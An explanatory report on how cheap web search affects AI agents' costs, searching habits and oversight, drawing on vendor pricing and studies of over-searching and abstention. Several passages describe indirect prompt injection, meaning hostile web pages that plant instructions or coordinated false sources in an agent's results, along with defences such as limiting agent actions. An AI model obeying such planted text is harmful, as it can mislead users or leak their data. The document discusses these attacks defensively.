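# How near-free web search changes what AI agents do and how people can oversee them

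## How an agent searches the web and what a search costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result until it has an answer. Web search is one of the most useful actions because prices, laws and league tables keep changing after a model's training ends. Companies that index the web charge for each query, which gave developers a reason to limit searches. By late 2026, the cheapest of these services charged a fortieth of a cent per query.

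A price that low removes one reason for an agent to stop looking things up. Agents may then search more than they need to or trust what they find too much, but the price alone doesn't determine whether they do. More searching also exposes the model to more text written by strangers, some of them hostile. It leaves a longer record of queries and sources, which could help the people who oversee the agent or give them more than they can review. Much of this depends on how the search loop works and on the total cost of a search.

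### The loop

The harness is the software between the model and the web. It gives the model tools, runs the model's tool calls, and can limit or log them. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a typical cycle. The harness gives the model a task and a search tool. The model either answers from what it learned in training or writes a query. The harness sends the query to a search service, which returns a list of results, each with an address, a title, a date and usually some text from the page. The list goes into the model's context, the text the model reads before each step. The model then writes another query, requests a page, or answers.

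A language model keeps only its context from one step to the next, so at every step it rereads the whole context, including earlier search results. The operator pays for every token the model reads (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). Anthropic bills search results as input tokens while the model keeps searching, and again in later turns of the same conversation.

The guide's sample exchange uses one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens to find the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The sample is meant to show a format, but it is an odd choice because the same guide says Claude answers questions about established facts without searching. According to Anthropic, questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. A developer can set a search budget, which limits the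 number or total price of an agent's searches. Anthropic's version caps the number of searches in a turn. A failed search counts toward the cap, but Anthropic does not charge for it.

A search call is one query sent to a search service. A page read is the text of a web page entering the model's context. The number of page reads per search call varies. Exa, a search company that sells mainly to developers of agents, includes up to ten results in the basic price of a request, so a single call can put parts of ten pages in front of the model. A page can also arrive without a search. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes how the model can open a page directly when the conversation already contains its address. The vendor bills by the search call, but the text from page reads is what can inform the model, mislead it or carry an attack, and it also makes up most of the token bill.

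Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation at 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form at 125,000. Anthropic charges for these tokens but adds no fee for opening a page. At $8 per million input tokens, the rate for its strongest public model, the average page costs 2 cents to read once and the research paper costs a dollar.

The harness can also filter search results before they reach the context. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes a short program to do this. Filtering saves tokens on search-heavy tasks, though the model has to produce some extra output to write the program.

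### List prices in late 2026

Ceramic, a start-up co-founded by former Google vice-president Anna Patterson, has the lowest price. Its *Pricing* page lists 1,000 queries at $0.25, or $0.20 on a plan that costs $99 a month. Developers can also buy searches from Ceramic, Exa and Linkup through the network company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's announcement of 2 October, *Introducing Web Search API* (2026), the company charges the providers' list prices and records every request in the customer's logs.

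Most of Ceramic's competitors charge much more than it does. Brave (2026) charges $5 per 1,000 searches. Exa charges $4 per 1,000 for its fast "Lite" search and $7 for its standard one. Tavily charges $0.008 per credit, which comes to $8 per 1,000 basic searches at one credit each and $16 per 1,000 advanced searches at two. You.com offers 100 free searches a day without an account, then charges $5 per 1,000 (*Web Search APIs, priced per call*). Model companies charge more than most search providers, with OpenAI and Anthropic both at $10 per 1,000 searches plus the cost of tokens.

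| Service | 1,000 search calls | 1,000 pages by address | Free allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic | $0.25 | none listed | 1,000 queries, once |
| Exa | $4 (Lite), $7 (standard) | $1 | $10 of credit a month |
| Brave | $5 | none listed | $5 of credit a month |
| You.com | $5 | $1 | 100 searches a day |
| Tavily | $8 (basic), $16 (advanced) | $1.60 | 1,000 credits a month |
| Anthropic | $10 plus tokens | tokens only | none listed |
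| OpenAI | $10 plus tokens | none listed | none listed |

The figure for Brave's free credit comes from *Tavily Search API for AI Agents*, a software directory's page that also lists Tavily's rate as unchanged on 28 November 2026. At least one vendor, TinyFish, offers both search and page fetching free on every plan, according to Agari's *Exa Pricing in 2026*, an article on TinyFish's own site that recommends TinyFish over Exa.

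The lowest search prices can also rise. In March, TBPN Digest's *Ceramic AI wants to slash web search costs* (2026) put the going rate at $5 to $15 per 1,000 queries and Ceramic's target at 5 cents. Ceramic still quoted 5 cents in May, but by October it charged 25 cents. Ceramic is a young, venture-backed company, and a price that low may have more to do with winning customers than with the cost of running an index. Even after the increase, Ceramic charged a sixteenth of the next cheapest paid rate in the table, so "near-free" seems a fair description of the search an agent can buy, though not of what most operators pay.

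### Twenty searches, worked through

If an agent makes twenty searches before it answers, the fees come to half a cent with Ceramic or 14 cents with Exa's standard search, according to 商傳媒's *Cloudflare 啟動 AI Agent 搜尋服務 每千次請求費用最低 0.25 美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Cloudflare's service.

Now the tokens. Say that each search adds 5,000 tokens of results to the context. That is in line with Anthropic's Shannon sample, and below the flat 8,000 tokens per search that OpenAI bills on two of its older small models. After the first search the model reads 5,000 tokens of results, after the second 10,000, and after the twentieth 100,000. The total is

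5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5,000 × 210 = 1,050,000 input tokens.

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new, and the other 950,000 are from results the model has already read at least once. If each of *n* searches adds *t* tokens, the model processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows roughly with the square of the number of searches. Forty searches would take 4.1 million tokens, nearly four times as many as twenty.

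Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's strongest public model. At that price, the twenty-search run costs $8.40 in input tokens alone, which is 60 times Exa's fee and 1,680 times Ceramic's.

Most operators can pay less than that because of caching. The model company stores its processing of the earlier context and charges much less to reuse it. Under Anthropic's five-minute scheme, storing costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, or $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, and reading the stored part back costs $0.20 per million. The 100,000 new tokens then cost $1.00 and the 950,000 repeated tokens cost $0.19, for a total of $1.19. That is still more than eight times Exa's fee and about 240 times Ceramic's.

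The same sum for other models, at the posted rates of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Input rate per million tokens | Twenty searches, no caching | Twenty searches, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $10.50 | $2.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $8.40 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $4.20 | $0.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $2.10 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.02 |

The bottom row shows the opposite for a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna, where Exa's 14 cents is more than the whole input bill, with or without caching. Moving from Exa to Ceramic cuts the cost of the cached run by about 83% with Luna and by about 10% with Fable 5.2. Cheap search therefore saves a much larger share of the cost with small models than with the strongest ones, so the claim that the price of search used to hold agents back is more plausible for small models.

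Ceramic argues on its product page, *The Web Search API Built for LLMs*, that the fee is the larger part: "Search costs more than intelligence". It compares $14 for 1,000 searches from a competitor with $2 for 1,000 answers from the model Grok 4.6. The $2 covers about 300 tokens of output per answer but no input, and search results are input. If each answer also takes in 5,000 tokens of results, 1,000 answers use five million input tokens, which cost $10 at GPT-6.1 Sol's rate and $40 at Fable 5.2's. Ceramic's claim therefore holds for a cheap model that searches once through an expensive service. For a mid-priced model the two costs are close, and for a strong model the claim is wrong, increasingly so as the number of searches rises.

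The worked example omits the task itself and the model's own writing, which add to the cost, and filtering, which reduces it. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and query at each of the twenty steps, Fable 5.2's output rate of $40 per million adds another 40 cents. If the filter kept only a fifth of each result, the cached input bill would drop to about 24 cents, close to Exa's fee. The prices of ready-made research runs suggest that most of the cost lies outside the search call. You.com charges half a cent for a search and 45 cents for its "Exhaustive" research run, which checks claims across dozens of sources, though some of the difference is presumably profit.

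Token prices are also falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at each date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from a test of PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, much steeper than the roughly 50-fold drop the average trend would give over the same period.

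Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates from about 21,000 posted prices that the price of AI at constant quality roughly halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The constant-quality figure is fragile (dropping benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes it by more than half its size), but the per-task finding is directly relevant to agents. An operator who holds performance fixed and shops for the cheapest model gets something like Roodman's decline, while one who always moves to the newest model and lets it think and search for longer may see no decline.

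With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut by 75% what it charges for text the model has already processed, which especially lowers the cost of long search runs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) predicted that the change would make long-running agents cheaper to operate. The twenty-search run with caching would have cost $2.20 on Fable 5, the previous model. It cost $1.49 on Fable 5.1 and costs $1.19 on Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2, re-reading old results costs more than reading new ones only after about a hundred searches.

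### When another search is worth making

Money is only part of the cost. Another search is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds the sum of four things:

gain > fee + token cost + delay + expected harm

The expected gain is how much the search is likely to improve the answer, times what that improvement is worth. The fee and the token cost are the amounts calculated above. Delay is the time someone spends waiting. Expected harm is the chance that the search makes things worse, times how much worse. A zero fee removes one of the four terms weighed against the gain and leaves the other three unchanged.

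After its twenty searches with Claude Fable 5.2, the agent could make one more. The model would then have to read 105,000 tokens to answer, which costs 7 cents with caching (5 cents for the new results and 2 cents for the old ones). Exa's fee adds 0.7 cents. If a correct answer is worth $10 to the user, the twenty-first search must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 0.77 percentage points to pay for itself through Exa, or by 0.7 points if the search is free. Without caching, the tokens cost 84 cents, so the search must raise the chance by more than 8 points, and Exa's fee makes little difference.

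Opening pages adds more delay than searching. Ceramic advertises responses in as little as 50 milliseconds, and Exa in 200 milliseconds to a second. You.com's *Web Search APIs, priced per call* lists a median of about 0.4 seconds for a search but 1 to 10 seconds for each page fetched by URL. At those speeds, twenty searches in a row take about 8 seconds, and opening twenty pages in a row takes 20 to 200 seconds. The model also needs time to read and write. These delays may not matter for a background job that runs overnight, but they can matter more than the price when a person is waiting at a screen.

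Expected harm is the hardest of the four to quantify. A page can be wrong, and the model may drop a correct answer in favour of the page's. A page can also contain instructions meant to change what the agent does, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Both risks come from reading pages, whatever the search fee. A search can also leave the answer no better or make it worse, as when the answer is already in the context or the question has no answer to find, and such a search is not worthwhile at any fee. Researchers have directly measured over-searching, which means continuing to search when another search does not improve the answer.

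The rule is of limited use for deciding in the moment whether to search, because the model can only estimate the gain beforehand, and a model that misjudges what it knows will misjudge the gain too. The estimate also has to account for later searches. A search that answers nothing can turn up the name or phrase that makes the next one succeed, so the gain from the first should include the value of the next. The rule works well enough for evaluating an agent afterwards, across many tasks with known answers, by comparing accuracy with and without the extra searches and weighing the difference against their cost.

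### Who pays

The four costs fall on different people. The operator, the person or company whose account the harness runs on, pays the fee and the tokens. The user waits. Harm may fall on the user or on someone who has never heard of the agent, such as a customer whose records the agent can open. An operator who sells a flat monthly subscription has a reason to cut searches that would have helped the user, while one who bills by the token has a reason to run unnecessary ones.

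Some vendors now let the agent pay for searches itself. Since November 2026, an agent that queries Brave without an account can receive a reply stating the price of that search. The agent then signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, resends the query, and gets the results with a receipt. The operator still pays, because it has to put money in the agent's wallet first, but the agent now receives the price of each search as it works.

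Websites also bear costs, which don't appear on any search bill. When a service answers from its own index, the site's server has already sent the page to the service's crawler (the program that collects pages). When an agent opens the live page, the server has to send it again. In both cases, a site that relies on advertising or subscriptions may supply the text without getting a human visitor in return. In the stopping rule, these costs belong under expected harm, as harm to others. An operator that counts only the costs on its own bill will leave them out and search somewhat more than it should.

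Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may take which pages. 商傳媒 reports that the three providers behind Cloudflare's service must respect this file, identify their crawlers and link to the original source. Ceramic tells sites that want to be in its index to add a line to the file admitting its crawler. A link helps a site only if a person follows it, though, and an agent that already has the text in its context has little need to follow it. Sharing revenue would benefit publishers more directly. TBPN Digest reports that in March 2026 Ceramic was negotiating to do this in exchange for access to paywalled material. A query sells for a fortieth of a cent, so a publisher's share would be very small.

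## Three views of what cheap search does to agents

People who build and study agents disagree about whether more searching makes an agent better and whether a lower fee makes it search more. Some think cheap search mainly helps, since an agent can use it to correct outdated knowledge and compare sources. Others consider it mainly a hazard because agents may search by habit and accept too much of what they find. A third view is that the fee matters little, because training determines how often an agent searches and its permissions determine how much damage a bad page can do.

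Only the companies that sell search discuss its price in much detail. Most of the researchers wrote about search in general, so any conclusion about falling prices is an inference from their work.

### Cheap search as a gain

The case for more searching starts with models' lack of recent information. According to *Why Web Search Is Now the Dominant Cost in Your AI Project* (2026), a post by the Ceramic team, a model's training data ends six to nine months before its public release. A new model is therefore already out of date, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) promised better accuracy on tasks that depend on recent information. Cloudflare presents search as the alternative to guessing web addresses or relying on old training data.

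The price of search affects how much searching operators let their agents do. According to the Ceramic post, developers who face high search fees reserve search for premium users, cap the number of searches in a session, skip search on low-stakes questions where it would still help, or leave it out of products built on small models. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Search Infrastructure* (Patterson, 2026) applies the argument to agents, which may send dozens of queries during one task as they verify facts, follow them up and compare sources. An operator worried about the bill limits those queries, leaving the agent "deliberately held back". If searches cost almost nothing, the operator could have the agent check every answer before a user reads it.

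Patterson co-founded Ceramic and so has an interest in agents searching more. The argument is more plausible for small models than for the strongest ones, because operators of the strongest models would still have a reason to cap searches to limit their token bills.

OpenAI has made the most direct claim that more searching improves answers. Its *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that spends up to half an hour reading the web and then writes a report with citations. In the company's tests on expert-level tasks, the agent did better the more it browsed and thought about what it had read. Because browsing and thinking increased together, the tests don't show that searching alone caused the improvement.

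Both laboratories also argue that search makes answers easier to check. Anthropic said that direct citations let users easily check facts, and OpenAI made a similar claim about its reports. A reader can open a cited page and compare it with the answer, but has no source to consult when a model answers from its own knowledge.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would go further and build models that have to search. In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models memorise too much and that this probably distracts them. Karpathy would prefer a small "cognitive core", perhaps with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that can reason, recognise what it doesn't know and look it up. Karpathy wasn't discussing the price of search, but such a model would need many searches, so cheap search would make it more practical. Karpathy still wanted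 the model to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that looks everything up can't reason on its own.

Karpathy also described a random web document from a training set as "total garbage". Search engines rank pages, so an agent should usually see something better than a random one. But a model that knows little has less to compare a page with and may be worse at noticing when the page is wrong, a problem the interview did not settle.

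The gain view would be much weaker if the searches that operators now forbid to save money didn't improve answers. Separately, its claim about oversight would fail if people rarely opened the citations, or opened them and still couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

### Cheap search as a hazard

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple and Duke University, argues that agents search badly. Much of it concerns questions with no definite answer. Some ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or omit something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The right response is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, perhaps while asking what the user meant.

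Search can make it harder for models to abstain. A search service will usually return something for the tiger question, so a model that would otherwise have spotted the false premise now has several pages of material from which to build an answer. Xie and colleagues call this "search-induced confusion". They found that search generally improves answers to answerable questions, but they argue that models can't distinguish these from unanswerable ones well enough to stop when they should.

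The risk extends to easy questions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compare a model's score on a question with and without a tool such as web search:

gain from searching = score with search − score without search

If the best possible score is 1 and the model scores 0.9 alone, search can add at most 0.1 but can take away as much as 0.9. To decide well whether to search, the model has to judge its need (whether it can answer adequately without help) and the search's utility (whether the result will improve the answer). Utility is harder to judge because it depends on what the search service will return. Wu and colleagues found that models misjudge both, and a lower search fee does not improve their judgement.

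Habit may make this worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models often called tools for problems they could reliably solve alone, and called them about as often when they knew more. The paper attributes this to models underestimating their own knowledge. It tested mainly mathematics problems, though, so the habit may not carry over to web search.

An agent that searches more also reads more text from strangers. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that reading many pages its user would never read makes an agent both useful and vulnerable, since anyone who can place text in its search results can influence the report. Most systems leave the model to judge which sources are credible. What the model reads also shapes its next queries, so a single page can redirect the rest of the research. Comparing sources helps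 less than it seems to, because one attacker can publish several pages that agree.

Luo and colleagues also dispute Anthropic and OpenAI's view that citations let readers catch errors. They argue that citations make a report *appear* verifiable, and that a reader may easily miss one false conclusion among dozens of correct references.

Some of the case for caution comes from OpenAI. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an agent working inside the company's web browser can encounter hostile instructions in emails, shared documents, forums and any web page. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve this problem. When it launched deep research, it also admitted that this tool might struggle to distinguish authoritative information from rumours.

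None of this shows that *cheap* search is the hazard unless lower fees lead to more searches. Critics of searching and companies that sell it both rely on that premise, which Ceramic states to its customers.

The view would be hard to maintain if agents that searched freely kept their correct answers when a page contradicted them and still declined to answer questions like the one about tigers. Its security argument would be weaker if hostile pages were so rare in ordinary search results that reading ten times as many results made no practical difference.

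### Training and permissions as the real causes

The view that the fee hardly matters combines two arguments, one about training and one about security, that different people have made for other purposes. Applying them to the fee is again an inference.

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, a correct attempt with nine searches earns the same reward as one with none. Searching raises the chance of a reward on hard questions and doesn't reduce the reward on easy ones, so the model learns to search by default.

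In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that as they trained an agent, attempts without any search almost disappeared, and the agent increasingly kept searching after it had found enough evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training models, describes the same behaviour in an agent whose reward ignored efficiency. The agent sent many near-identical queries without becoming more accurate. Zeng and colleagues also blame rewards that measure only correctness, along with models' poor sense of what they know.

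The habit can also come from accidents in the training data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added cues associated with searching to training examples, and agents learned to search the web on mathematics problems that called for running code. When the reward also depended on whether a tool was necessary, the needless searches went away, though the price of searching had not changed. The price affects a model's training only if developers build it into the reward.

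Tang and colleagues tried something close to that by subtracting a fixed penalty for search calls. The agent gave up searches it needed, its accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. They then had the agent attempt each question both with and without search. If it could answer reliably without search, they penalised every search; otherwise, they penalised only searches beyond the smallest number that had produced a correct answer. This reduced searching without the same loss of accuracy. The fixed penalty worked poorly in this case because it applied equally to useful and useless searches, as a search company's fee does.

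Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu make the security argument in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). An attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source), such as a web page, and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink), such as sending information to a third party. Shadwell and Spânu doubt that filters can catch the best attacks, because recognising a manipulative page can be as hard as recognising a lie. They want designers to expect some attacks to succeed and limit the consequences, much as a company lets support staff issue refunds but caps the amount. ChatGPT, for example, tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

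If they are right, an agent can read far more pages without a matching rise in the risk of theft or sabotage, as long as it can't act on what it reads without a check. But limiting an agent's actions does little to prevent misleading answers. Luo and colleagues note that deep research agents mostly just read the web and cause harm mainly through the content of their reports. An agent that can't send or buy anything can still recommend the wrong product. Limiting what it reads is a more direct remedy, and since February 2026 OpenAI has let users restrict deep research to sites they trust.

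The claim about price also has a gap, because the operator controls the harness and may care about the fee even if it doesn't affect the model. Wu and colleagues warn that paid services can make up most of the cost of an agent's work. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a larger search budget alone did little for agents, which fits the view. But they also found that agents searched differently when the harness showed them their remaining budget, which is hard to square with it.

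A test of this view would keep the model and its permissions the same and change only the price of search. If the agent searched much more when the price fell, either because the operator lifted a cap or because the model could see the price, then the fee would matter. The claim about security would be in doubt if serious harm kept rising with the number of pages read, even under strict limits on what the agent could do.

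### Where the predictions differ

Few of these people have addressed every question in the table. Where they haven't, the table gives the answer their reasons imply.

| Question | Mainly a gain | Mainly a hazard | Training and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents search more than they need? | Seldom; extra searches usually correct or confirm an answer | Often, especially on easy and unanswerable questions | It depends on what training rewarded |
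| Does a lower fee lead to more searches? | Yes, as operators lift caps | Yes, and many of the added searches are needless | Hardly, unless the model learns or sees a price |
| What happens when a page contradicts the model? | The page usually corrects outdated knowledge | The model too often drops a correct answer | It varies with training, whatever the fee |
| Does more reading make attacks more dangerous? | Somewhat, but comparing sources exposes many bad pages | Yes, roughly in step with the pages read | Exposure rises, but permissions limit the damage |
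| Can people oversee the agent? | Yes, by following its citations | Poorly; citations reassure readers who don't check them | Mainly by controlling risky actions; the number of searches says little |

The views conflict less than they appear to in the table. Search can correct last year's price for a train ticket, but it can also lead the same model to invent an answer about tigers' eggs, so how much it helps or harms depends partly on what users ask. Xie and colleagues report both effects, and they too link wasteful behaviour to training that rewards only the final result. OpenAI's promotion of long searches is compatible with its warnings about hostile pages and the limits it recommends on what agents can do.

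On attacks, the disagreement is mostly about which part of one product to work on:

expected damage = hostile pages read × chance that each one succeeds × damage when it does

Cheap search can raise the first factor, but training can lower the second and permissions can lower the third. A large enough reduction in either would offset the extra reading, so someone can accept the hazard view's account of exposure and still think permissions are the better remedy.

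The conflict over price is harder to reconcile. If a lower fee doesn't change how much agents search, it will bring neither the better-checked answers Ceramic promises nor the feared flood of bad pages. Searching would still have benefits and dangers, but the lower price would not cause them.

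## Whether agents search more than they need

An agent might search too much because it looks things up whether or not that helps, or because it misjudges when to search, wasting searches on some questions and skipping useful ones on others. An operator who set a tight limit on searches would restrain the first kind of agent with little harm to its answers, but would make the second kind worse on questions where it already stops too soon. To tell them apart, researchers run the same model on the same questions with different amounts of searching.

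### Questions with and without an answer

Xie and colleagues built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them answerable and half not. They matched the two halves for meaning and length so that neither would be harder to read. For instance, they paired an unanswerable question about tigers' eggs with one asking how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. They also removed questions that might have become answerable since they were written, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive at the time.

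Nine models answered every question with and without search. The search tool returned three 100-word passages from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and each model could search up to ten times per question. One of the nine, GPT-4o-mini, also graded all the responses, including its own.

| Kind of question | Correct answers, no search | Correct answers, search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, search |
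|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premises | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer by 7 points. If every mistake counts equally, search improves the total score unless about two-thirds or more of the questions have no answer, which seems unlikely in ordinary use. But some mistakes are worse than others. When the model Kimi-K2 was asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, it answered without search that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania. The first answer is probably better for the user.

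Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, so the published 54.7% also appears to be a little too high.) The eight models' 2.5-point drop is hard to distinguish from marking errors, since a person who checked 100 of the judge's decisions on abstention disagreed with 16. The judge's instructions may also have disadvantaged models that search, because they count a response as a failure if the model expresses doubt but keeps searching without questioning the query.

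The evidence that search makes models answer unanswerable questions is weaker than it looks from the averages, at least for the larger models tested. The gain in answer accuracy is much better supported, since all nine models improved by at least ten points.

### The cost of a correct response

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent searched too much, because a useless search may leave the answer unchanged. Xie and colleagues therefore calculate Tokens Per Correctness, the average cost of each correct response, counting both right answers and right abstentions. For one question,

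cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × search calls

and for a whole test,

Tokens Per Correctness = total cost of all questions ÷ number of correct responses

One unit is the cost of generating one token. An input token counts as a quarter of a unit because model companies charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes.

Suppose an agent generates 1,000 tokens, reads 8,000 and makes four searches to respond to a question. The cost is 1,000 units for generating, 2,000 for reading and 2,000 for searching, or 5,000 in total. If the agent responds correctly to half of such questions, its Tokens Per Correctness is 10,000. Free searches would only lower the cost per question to 3,000 units, because the agent would still have to read the results and write the answer.

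But the weight of 500 per search appears to be a mistake. The paper bases it on a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and GPT-4o-mini's rate of $0.60 per million output tokens, and at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. The example would then cost about 36,000 units, and free search would remove more than 90% of that. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Exa's standard search, one search costs only as much as 175 output tokens, so the example costs 3,300 units and free search would remove about a fifth. The published costs therefore make searching look much cheaper than it was for a small model, though the accuracy figures don't depend on the weight.

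Even with the low weight, search doubled the average cost of a correct response, from 382 units to 765. For most models, answering a question that had no answer had the highest cost, because they often kept searching for one.

Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini its own web search tool and raised the search limit from 0 to 19 to find when additional searches stopped helping.

| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Units per correct response |
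|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8% | 7,666 |
| 15 | 60.3% | 8,720 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at a limit of about seven searches, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. As a result, the total score barely changed after three searches, while the cost of each correct response nearly doubled. Since the cost rose, o4-mini must have used at least some of the extra searches it was allowed.

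Searches can be worthwhile even when they raise the cost per correct response. Multiplying that cost by the share of correct responses gives the cost per question, which rose by about 2,400 units between no searches and a limit of three. o4-mini's share of correct responses rose by 3.45 percentage points, so each additional correct response cost about 70,000 units. At Fable 5.2's output rate, that would be roughly $2.80, which is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth $10. Raising the limit from three to 19 added another 2,600 units per question and slightly lowered the score, so by this measure the additional searches were wasteful at any price per unit.

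Xie and colleagues also counted unnecessary searches directly. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer, removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last, and made the model answer using the results that remained. Across six models, the average run contained 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% more than needed, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

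The count treats a search that confirmed a correct answer as unnecessary, even though it was uncertain at the time whether the answer was correct. It also leaves out questions the model got wrong, which may have involved some of the longest and least useful searches. So it probably overstates unnecessary searching on easy questions and misses much of it on harder ones.

### Poor sources, longer reasoning and better prompts

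The quality of the search index greatly affected the cost. Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia. For six models, the cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times its previous level, while accuracy fell by only about a point and the models abstained about as often. The researchers attribute the increase to extra searches, which is plausible because an agent that finds nothing useful is likely to search again. An operator could therefore spend more with a cheap search service that has a poor index than with a more expensive one that has a good index.

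The same models answered correctly slightly more often with the live web than with Wikipedia (72.3% against 71.4%), but abstained correctly less often (46.5% against 50.2%). Xie and colleagues suspect that conflicting web pages make it harder to recognise that a question has no answer.

They also report that more reasoning makes over-searching worse, but the evidence is weak. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, correct answers went from 74.1% to 74.6% and correct abstentions from 46.6% to 45.4%. With 594 questions of each kind, that is three more correct answers and seven fewer correct abstentions. The cost per correct response nearly tripled, but that figure includes reasoning tokens, so o4-mini may have thought longer without searching more. The expense is clearer for a version built for deep research, which had the best answer accuracy in its family but cost 38,900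 units per correct response, 221 times as much as GPT-4o-mini without search.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, while its abstention held steady or improved a little after a run of unanswerable ones. An agent that has just found several answers in a row may therefore be less likely to abstain when the next question has none.

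Simple changes to the prompt made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. With the ordinary prompt, the six models abstained on 50.2% of these questions. Warning them that a question might have no answer raised the rate to 60.2%, and adding worked examples raised it to 63.4%. With a third prompt, which told the model to first classify the question as answerable or not, the rate was 61.5%. All three prompts lowered the cost of a correct response, by between 9% and 24%, and reduced answer accuracy by less than two points on average.

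Some models lost more than that. GPT-4o-mini's answer accuracy fell from 71.7% to 65.6% when it had to classify questions first, presumably because it rejected some it could have answered. The best prompt also depends on what users ask. Going by the averages for the prompt with worked examples, and again counting every mistake equally, the gain in correct abstentions outweighs the loss of correct answers only if at least 12% of the questions have no answer. An operator whose users nearly always ask answerable questions would do better with the ordinary prompt.

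Adding material to the search index helped much less. For each question, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents explaining why the information was unavailable, and correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The search tool may have rarely returned these documents, or the model may have seen them alongside several others that seemed to contain an answer.

### When the model decides whether to search

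A model with access to search may not use it, and an average score can hide good and bad decisions about when to search, because they cancel out. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each question in three ways: without search, with a required search, and with the model free to choose. By comparing the first two scores, they could see whether searching was the better choice in hindsight, and then check how often the model made the better choice on its own.

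The experiments used three sets of prompts. In the first, the model had to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and things from real ChatGPT conversations. The second had 500 questions that users had asked in those conversations. The third had 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born. For the first two sets, the score is the share of factual claims that a checking model found to be correct. For the short questions, each answer is marked right or wrong.

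The table shows GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The figures in brackets are the shares of questions on which the model searched, or on which searching was the better choice in hindsight.

| Model and questions | No search | Forced search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
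| GPT-5.5, user questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| GPT-5.5, short questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
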